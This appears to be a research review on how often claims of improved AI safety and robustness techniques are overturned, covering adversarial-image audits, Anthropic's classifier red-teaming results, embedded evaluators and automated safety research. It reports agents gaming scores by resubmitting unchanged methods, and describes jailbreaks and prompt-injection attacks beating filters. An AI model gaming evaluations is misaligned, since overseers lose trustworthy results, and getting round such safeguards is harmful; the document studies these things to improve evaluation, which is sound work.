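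Carlini and colleagues had recommended most of these practices in their 2019 guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked researchers to state a precise threat model, design attacks for each defence, and release code and trained models. A year later, Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could badly overestimate robustness. They thought this was because researchers had no reliable test that worked without tuning for each new defence.

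AutoAttack removed much of that tuning, but it still overestimated the robustness of the MeanSparse networks. RobustBench therefore lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found alongside the AutoAttack score, and ranks networks by the lower figure. But in July 2026, Bunzel still described a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, citing its outdated score of 75.28%.

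## How do AI companies and automated researchers support claims of improvement?

Outsiders could correct the MeanSparse networks' scores because anyone can download the networks and attack them. AI companies usually keep the safeguards on their commercial models private, so most of the evidence that a new safeguard beats an old one comes from the companies themselves.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

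Anthropic has published unusually detailed comparisons of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Both are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

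Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could beat this design by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. This cost more to run, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on the activations of the Claude model that is writing the answer. The probe costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system judges those exchanges by the combined score

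z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

To compare the versions, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000 to people who attacked them (red-teaming). The attackers looked for a single strategy that would get answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions and a language model rated those answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

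| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused (%) | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

Four attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme got all eight answers from either of the last two versions. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

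The final version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are very small. The first design and the final version had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If the two were equally secure, the final version would still have one or none about 15% of the time by chance. There is stronger evidence that the three newer versions combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, are more secure than the first design. Chance would produce a split that favourable less than 5% of the time. Judging the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but the test can't show that the final version is more secure than the two-stage one. These calculations also somewhat overstate the evidence, because they treat the attempts as independent, when one skilled person may find several vulnerabilities.

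The conditions also changed between versions. The filters protected different Claude models. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two versions. It also gave the attackers practice questions, which should have helped them, and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The lower rewards may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on six or seven questions, though these would still have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

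The final version refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the rebuilt first design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, which makes the fall look larger, at 87%. The final version also refused more than the two-stage version did. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so these figures don't measure over-refusal alone.

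The reduction in computation is much clearer, although not all of it comes from the new design. The two-stage version used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a threefold reduction came from a newer, better-optimised classifier alone, an upgrade the first design never received. The further eightfold reduction in the final version is about what the probe should produce, because it both replaced a classifier that had used 77% of the computation and nearly halved the traffic sent to the second stage.

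Outside testers had more success than the results of the reward programme suggest. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks (single strategies that work on most questions in a subject) for the two-stage version, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort. The final version faced only about a third as many attempts in the programme, so the fact that nobody found a universal jailbreak for it there is weak evidence that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions. They do not say which testers found the jailbreaks, or how well the final version resisted these groups.

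Other researchers can repeat some of this work. The formulas for training the probe are public, so researchers could build one for an open model and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the public collection WildChat, as Anthropic did. They can also attack Claude. But they can't run the four versions side by side, as Nasr and colleagues did with prompt-injection filters such as PromptGuard, because Anthropic did not publish the classifiers or the attack records. The figures for refusals and cost come from private traffic and systems. Anthropic has good reason to keep questions about weapons secret, but this means only Anthropic can check the comparison.

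### Outside assessors

A company can instead let selected outsiders examine private evidence. The terms of this access used to be restrictive. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

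In November, METR stated its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe what was missing. The assessment concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but a review of a safeguard could have the same problem. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a UK parliamentary committee's request for the full version and accepted that the removals make METR's work hard for others to verify.

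In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce also plans to report which requests for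 access OpenAI declined.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal computations, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz considers close to contract work.

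None of these announced tasks compares a new safeguard with an older one, though Transluce could find faults in the tests used in such comparisons. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for assessors to verify or falsify. This approach would suit improvement claims better. If Anthropic stated that its final classifiers were more secure than the two-stage version, an assessor with access to both could test the claim by giving the same attackers equal time against each.

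### Agents that attack published defences

Retesting a defence properly takes expert time, because someone has to design an attack for it. AI agents might save much of that time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break 75 defences for image classifiers. An agent gets the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change them, and has to write a program that alters the images. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

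For 51 of the defences, the agents had to work with original research code. Carlini and colleagues had found 211 suitable papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from only 46. The other 24 defences were published methods rewritten as simply as possible for a course on attacking classifiers.

| Agent's model | Tidy course code broken | Original research code broken |
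|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

A chart caption in the paper gives 9 of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap between the two kinds of code is large either way. Much of the difficulty was programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and could compute gradients through 22 of them. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. A defence may therefore have survived because its code was old, rather than because it was strong. But the agents also failed to find ways around defences that masked their gradients, which is the skill that human retests have most depended on.

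These scores come from models released by early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. In 2026, for example, agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks with success rates close to the original ones. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what current agents could do with the same defences.

An agent could break every weak defence without showing which of two defences is better. Suppose a new defence has 90% accuracy on unaltered images and a reported 55% under attack, while an older one has 50% under attack. An agent that lowers the new defence's accuracy to 46% has probably overturned the claim of improvement, but the benchmark would still count the defence as unbroken. To test the claim, the agent would have to attack both defences and compare the results.

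### Agents that develop safety techniques

AI agents also produce new techniques, which lead to new claims of improvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods for open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the scores to improve their next attempts. Each team could work for up to 48 hours.

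Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks. If a model's score on benchmark b was s₀ before training and s₁ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method closed this share of the gap:

c_b = (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ · c₂ · … · c_k)^(1/k). A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

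The main baseline was the same model before the agents trained it. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the best-scoring method beat this baseline for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues then used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen ones again with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through open-ended conversations. The chosen methods beat the baseline in almost every comparison, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not just their benchmark scores.

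This is weaker evidence that the agents improved on existing techniques, because most of their methods were versions of published ones. For example, 95% of their methods for reducing power-seeking used preference training, mostly DPO. A stronger baseline would be the best published method for each kind of misbehaviour, tuned for as long as the agents had worked.

The second baseline consisted of 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had a usable human idea to beat on only four.

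The agents also had two large advantages. They could test and revise their ideas, while each human researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and, as in a search over settings, more attempts make a high score by chance more likely. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 scores would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.6 for the best of four human ideas, each averaged over three runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own, which suggests that much of their lead came from being able to revise.

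Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded all 39. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

The code and benchmarks are public, so outsiders can repeat the work on open models, but not a further experiment in which a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent raised the model's Petri score to 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. In this experiment the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

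### Judging research without a score

The agents succeeded at problems where they could check on a benchmark whether a method worked. Choosing which research to pursue gives no such feedback. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well models make such choices. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals, and *TasteVal* (2026) compares models' judgement about experiments with that of human experts.

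*IdeaTaste* (2026) scores how closely research proposals written by models match the papers that researchers published in 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, using literature available in 2025. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

Experts also compared the AI proposals with the human papers, without knowing which were which, because a different approach isn't necessarily worse. The AI proposals trailed most on likelihood of success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

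Poor judgement matters most where it can't be corrected using a benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer might then be wrongly confident that a new technique is an improvement.

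## How often are claims of improvement overturned?

Nobody keeps a register of improvement claims, so we can only estimate from samples how often they are overturned. A good sample would include claims regardless of how their retests turned out, and would test each new technique and its baseline in the same way. Croce and Hein's 2020 retest of defences for image classifiers still comes closest to this.

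### How AutoAttack works

A developer who tests a defence with ordinary PGD has to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make the defence look strong. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no such choices. The four attacks in AutoAttack therefore have fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and halves them if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far. This attack tries to raise cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
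- A second version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the limit.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search.

The different loss in the second attack deals with a weakness that defensive distillation had exposed. In its simplest form it is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

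where z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5. Cross-entropy would become almost exactly zero, and its gradient would vanish.

The attacks fail on different defences, which is why they are combined. Against k-Winners-Take-All, the defence meant to make gradients useless, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. Across the deterministic networks, the second version of Auto-PGD was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network.

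Fixed settings make scores more comparable because a defence's score no longer depends on how hard its developers tried to break it. Some scores may still be less accurate than others, since a defence may happen to resist all four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same image. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. On the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested with ε = 8, the median drop was 4 points. These drops don't show how many improvement claims failed, because the baseline's score fell too.

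### Seven claims out of sixteen

Mądry and colleagues' network had a reported score of 47.04%, and 16 of the other 24 CIFAR-10 networks had higher reported scores. Under AutoAttack, the older network scored 44.04%. Nine of the 16 still scored higher and seven scored lower, so by this count 44% of the apparent improvements were overturned.

Zhang and Xu's network had the highest reported score of the 25 but ranked 17th under AutoAttack. The network with the second-highest reported score ranked 22nd, and the one with the third-highest, from Carmon and colleagues, ranked first. Among the 16, the rank correlation between reported and retested scores was −0.21, so the reported scores did not indicate which network was the most robust.

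Six of the ten networks with reported leads of more than 7 points fell below the baseline, compared with one of the six with smaller leads. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the evidence that large leads are less reliable is weak. The pattern is plausible, though, because a test that fails badly produces a very high score, so the highest reported scores are likely to include those from the worst tests.

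The 44% depends on what counts as a claim. Two of the seven overturned results come from one paper, and two others come from papers that a conference had rejected. One of the nine networks that stayed ahead comes from a software library, not a paper. The 44% also depends on the baseline figure, because Mądry and colleagues had also reported 45.21% under a slightly stronger attack. The table shows how the count changes.

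| What counts as a claim | Claims | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Every network reported above 47.04% | 16 | 7 (44%) |
| The same, with one claim per source | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| The same, with accepted papers only | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Every network reported above 45.21% | 18 | 9 (50%) |

Even if the 16 networks were a random sample of such claims, the 95% confidence interval for the share overturned would run from about 20% to 70%. Two of the 16 results are also close to ties. Pang and colleagues' network finished 0.56 points below the baseline, and one network whose claimed improvement held up finished only 0.79 points above it.

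The networks also differed in more than their training methods. Only four of the 16 used the same network design as the baseline. Three of those four stayed ahead, by 5.1, 3.4 and 0.8 points, and the other fell almost 10 points behind. The three highest-scoring networks had trained on additional images, and the fourth-highest was twice as wide as the baseline. Two of the seven that fell behind were much smaller than the baseline, so their training methods may be better than their scores suggest. The original papers had also used different attacks, and some had tested only part of the image collection.

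### Would stronger attacks change the count?

Later attacks are unlikely to reduce the count of seven, because they can only lower those seven scores further, and the baseline's score has stayed at 44.04%. They could still push some of the remaining nine below the baseline.

Later attacks have lowered many AutoAttack scores. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to choose which attacks to combine. The program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that defeat the most additional images per step. They built one combination for each of two ways of measuring the size of a change to an image, and ran them without further tuning on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. For 29 of these defences, the score was lower than any previously known. AutoAttack is therefore a weaker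 guide to exact scores, but lower scores overturn a claim of improvement only if the new technique's score falls further than its baseline's.

AutoAttack's estimates of robustness can be much less accurate for defences it was not designed to test. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that adjust the image or the network for each input. One of them adds a neural ODE to a network trained with TRADES. Its developers had run AutoAttack on the combined network. They had also run it on the TRADES network alone and tested the combined network on the resulting images.

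Preparing images on the starting network is a sensible check, but AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network it is attacking. The TRADES network resisted most attacks, so most of the images in the check were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops once the label changes, so the altered images were often only just mislabelled. With this procedure, the combined network had 60.9% robust accuracy on 1,000 images. Croce and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD to raise the loss on every image as far as possible, and accuracy fell to 52.2%. The TRADES network alone scored 53.9%, so the apparent gain of 7 points became a loss of 1.7 points.

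They made the same comparison for the other eight defences. Of the nine, four made the network they were added to less robust, one made no difference, and four helped. But the four that helped were added to networks with little or no robustness. The most successful raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 33.7% but made classifying an image take 176 times as long. Ordinary adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy without slowing classification.

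Automating the design of attacks for particular defences is another way to find AutoAttack's mistakes. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches combinations of known techniques for the strongest attack on a given defence. The tool partly rediscovered some attacks that experts had designed by hand, and improved on others. It can only combine techniques that someone has already added, so experts still have to invent new ones. Tramèr and colleagues had argued a year earlier that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and the tool weakens that argument without refuting it.

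### Broken defences and changed orders

Other audits (studies that retest several published techniques) often report more dramatic totals. Some measured whether an attacker could break each defence, and others measured whether each defence did better than a baseline.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time. They used 100 test cases and agents based on two small models. Without any defence, ordinary injections had succeeded 56% of the time against one agent and 9% against the other. We can't tell from these figures how an undefended agent would have done against attacks as strong as the adaptive ones, so a defence that failed more than half the time may still have been better than nothing. Zhan and colleagues warn against ranking the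 defences by how well they stop attacks, because the study did not measure their effect on ordinary tasks.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared five newer privacy defenses with an older one, DP-SGD. All six are meant to prevent an attacker from working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. DP-SGD limits how much each record can affect training and adds random noise. This provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy but usually makes the model less accurate. The newer methods offer no guarantee, but their developers had argued that they balanced privacy and accuracy better.

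None of the original papers compared its method with a version of DP-SGD that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues used recent improvements and less noise to raise DP-SGD's accuracy to at least 88%, about the same as the newer methods. Using so little noise made DP-SGD's privacy guarantee meaningless, but the newer methods had no guarantee either. The tuned DP-SGD leaked less than all five newer methods, and the ranking of those five also changed completely.

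The audit also measured the most exposed records instead of the average record. An average can hide a serious leak. If a system revealed whether one person's record was used but protected everyone else's, the attacker's average detection rate in a test with 50,000 records would rise by at most about 0.002 percentage points. The new measure is better for a person worried about their own data, but the original claims used an average, so the audit does not show that all five would fail by their own standard.

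The table lists the main audits of safety and privacy techniques.

| Year | Audit | Sample | How the researchers chose it | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors of adversarial images | The first seven papers on the subject | All 10 evaded; 5 gave no added protection | Both |
| 2018 | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | 9 image defences | Papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 6 broken fully, 1 partly | Mainly breakage |
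| 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | 13 image defences | Accepted papers, one for each idea | All 13 weakened | Mainly breakage |
| 2020 | Croce and Hein | 16 networks reported above the baseline | Recent papers with usable models or code | 7 fell below the baseline | Order |
| 2022 | Croce and colleagues | 9 defences that adjust to each input | A representative variety | 5 no better than the network alone | Order |
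| 2024 | Aerni and colleagues | 5 privacy defences | Representative examples | All 5 worse than a tuned older method | Order |
| 2025 | Zhan and colleagues | 8 prompt-injection defences | A representative and practical subset | All 8 broken | Breakage |
| 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | 12 defences for language models | A wide range of techniques | All 12 broken, most over 90% of the time | Breakage |

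The totals are highest in the rows that record only whether a defence was broken. In the three audits of image classifiers that compared defences with a baseline, about half the defences were no better than the baseline (5 of 10, 7 of 16 and 5 of 9). Each audit used a different baseline. The 10 detectors were compared with having no detector, the 16 networks with an older defence, and the 9 later defences with the network they were added to.

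The ICLR 2018 audit allows a partial comparison. Four of the defences it broke used CIFAR-10 and the same limit on changes as Mądry and colleagues' network. Without added adversarial training, they scored 0%, 0%, 5% and 9%, while that network scored 47%.

### What thirteen failures out of thirteen would prove

If a random sample of n defences all failed, we could calculate how low the true failure rate might be. Let p be the share of all defences that would fail. The chance that all n fail is pⁿ, so the 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

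p = 0.05^(1/n).

For 13 out of 13, the bound is 0.05^(1/13), or about 79%. For 12 out of 12 it is 78%, and for 8 out of 8 it is 69%.

None of these samples was random. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, but they knew the earlier failures well when they chose and may have favoured papers where they could see a likely weakness.

Auditors who prefer to test weak defences could produce the same result. Suppose half of all defences are weak, but auditors are ten times as likely to choose a weak one as a strong one. Each chosen defence then has a 10/11 chance of being weak, and all 13 will be weak about 29% of the time. The true rate could therefore be far below 79% despite the perfect score. The score also counts defences that did worse than claimed, which is a looser standard than doing no better than a baseline.

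The ICLR 2018 audit has less of this problem because it covered every accepted defence except two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. If we add those three and assume their claims were sound, the failure rate falls from 7 of 9 to 7 of 12, or 58%. Both rates cover only one conference in one year.

### Biases in both directions

Published failure rates are too high for several reasons. One is that researchers have little incentive to publish failed attempts to break a defence, so the published record contains more successful attacks than unsuccessful ones.

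Large audits can introduce errors. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the published version is broken, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings. The audit by Zhan and colleagues has a similar risk, since they rebuilt all eight defences on models they chose. Nasr and colleagues reduced this risk by generally following the test in each original paper.

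Other factors make the rate too low. Nobody independently retests most papers, so their claims stand by default. People may also be less willing to share weak defences, though nobody has measured this. If they are, the models that Croce and Hein could not obtain would have failed more often than those they tested.

A claim that survives an audit may also fail later. The neural ODE defence scored well against AutoAttack, for example, so a count based on that score would have listed it as a success. These biases may not cancel out, and their sizes are unknown, so there is no reliable way to correct the observed rates for them.

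### Audits in other parts of machine learning

One of the best samples comes from research on programs that recommend products or films to users. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) searched the proceedings of six conference series from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed a new neural network for recommendation. They found 26 and could reproduce the set-up of 12. They then properly tuned a standard group of older methods, trying 50 combinations of settings for each.

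Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, outperformed eight of the 12 neural networks. When the researchers added other older methods that did not use neural networks, that number rose to 11. The remaining one was clearly better on only one dataset.

Because 14 of the 26 papers could not be reproduced, the failure rate is uncertain. It would be 42% (11 of 26) if the claims in all 14 were correct, and 96% (25 of 26) if they were all wrong. Audits of safety techniques have the same uncertainty, but few report how many relevant papers they had to leave out.

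The audit was also stricter than the original papers, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues compared every network with a group of older methods, including some that the original researchers had not tried. A network may therefore have beaten the baselines in its original paper even if the paper's claim of progress over older methods in general was wrong.

Metric learning trains networks to place similar items, such as photographs of the same kind of bird, close together. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) looked at four years of papers that reported large gains, often more than doubling the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. When they trained the methods with the same network and tuned them with the same care, most performed about equally well.

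Much of the apparent progress came from unequal comparisons. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a newer network, ResNet50, and compared its results with those of methods using GoogleNet. Musgrave and colleagues tested both networks before any metric learning. On a collection of bird photographs, ResNet50 scored 48.7% and GoogleNet 41.1%, so the new method started 7.6 points ahead. Many papers had also used the test images to decide when to stop training. The audit supports a judgement about the field as a whole but does not count how many individual claims failed.

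Claims about training speed have more often been narrowed than overturned. Optimisers are the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, and developers of newer ones had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tuned the optimisers equally and found that the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

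These fields have no attacker, so weak attacks cannot explain their results. Poorly tuned baselines and unequal conditions were enough to produce them. Safety research has the same problems, and strong attacks are also hard to find, so there is no reason to expect a lower failure rate.

### How long a reversal takes

Known reversals in research on image classifiers usually came within about a year of the original claim. Carlini and Wagner retested detection methods from the previous year. The retest of the ICLR 2018 defences appeared in February 2018, before the conference took place. Of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in February 2020, 12 came from papers dated 2019 or 2020. The papers behind Croce and Hein's seven reversals also date from 2019 and 2020.

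These times are misleadingly short because auditors tend to choose recent papers, and claims that nobody has retested aren't counted. Suppose 40 claims are wrong, and researchers expose ten of them within a year but never examine the other 30. The average time to reversal would be less than a year, although three-quarters of the wrong claims would still stand. To estimate the time properly, researchers would have to follow all the claims from one conference and record how many were still untested after each year.

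Other fields have taken longer to check such claims. Claims in metric learning had built up over four years before Musgrave and colleagues audited them. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning that examined more than 16 prominent publications, going back up to six years, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their developers had claimed.

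### Overturned claims that people still cite

Readers may never hear that a claim has been overturned. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences generally have no process for attaching a correction to a published paper and cannot make its authors withdraw it. Critics often publish on blogs or social media instead. One researcher found that a new optimiser had beaten only a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter because they believed other researchers would not value a paper about it.

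Award-winning papers can contain such mistakes too. One that won a prize at the ICML conference in 2022 claimed that a way of compressing training data also protected privacy. Carlini and others replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that a standard older method was better in every respect.

Some critiques reach far fewer readers than the work they criticise. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a published critique of a well-known 2019 paper on why adversarial examples exist has 2% as many citations as the paper itself. They also mention Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, which has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

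Errors can also spread into later research. An influential OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback gave a formula for how far a model's output shifts when it generates several answers and keeps the best. Other researchers used it to study what happens when a model is trained too hard against a reward model. The formula later turned out to give only a loose upper bound, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to recheck the studies that relied on it.

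These are selected examples, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because little systematic research exists. Citation counts are a poor measure of how many researchers still believe a claim, since many papers cite a broken defence as a warning. A better measure would be how many papers in a sample of those citing the defence repeat its original score without mentioning the retest, as Bunzel does with the outdated MeanSparse score.

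Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a separate track for refutations and critiques, with the same prestige as their other papers. That would probably expose more failed claims and make them easier to find. But if the track accepted only refutations, retests that confirmed a claim would still go unpublished, and the published failure rate would become even less representative.
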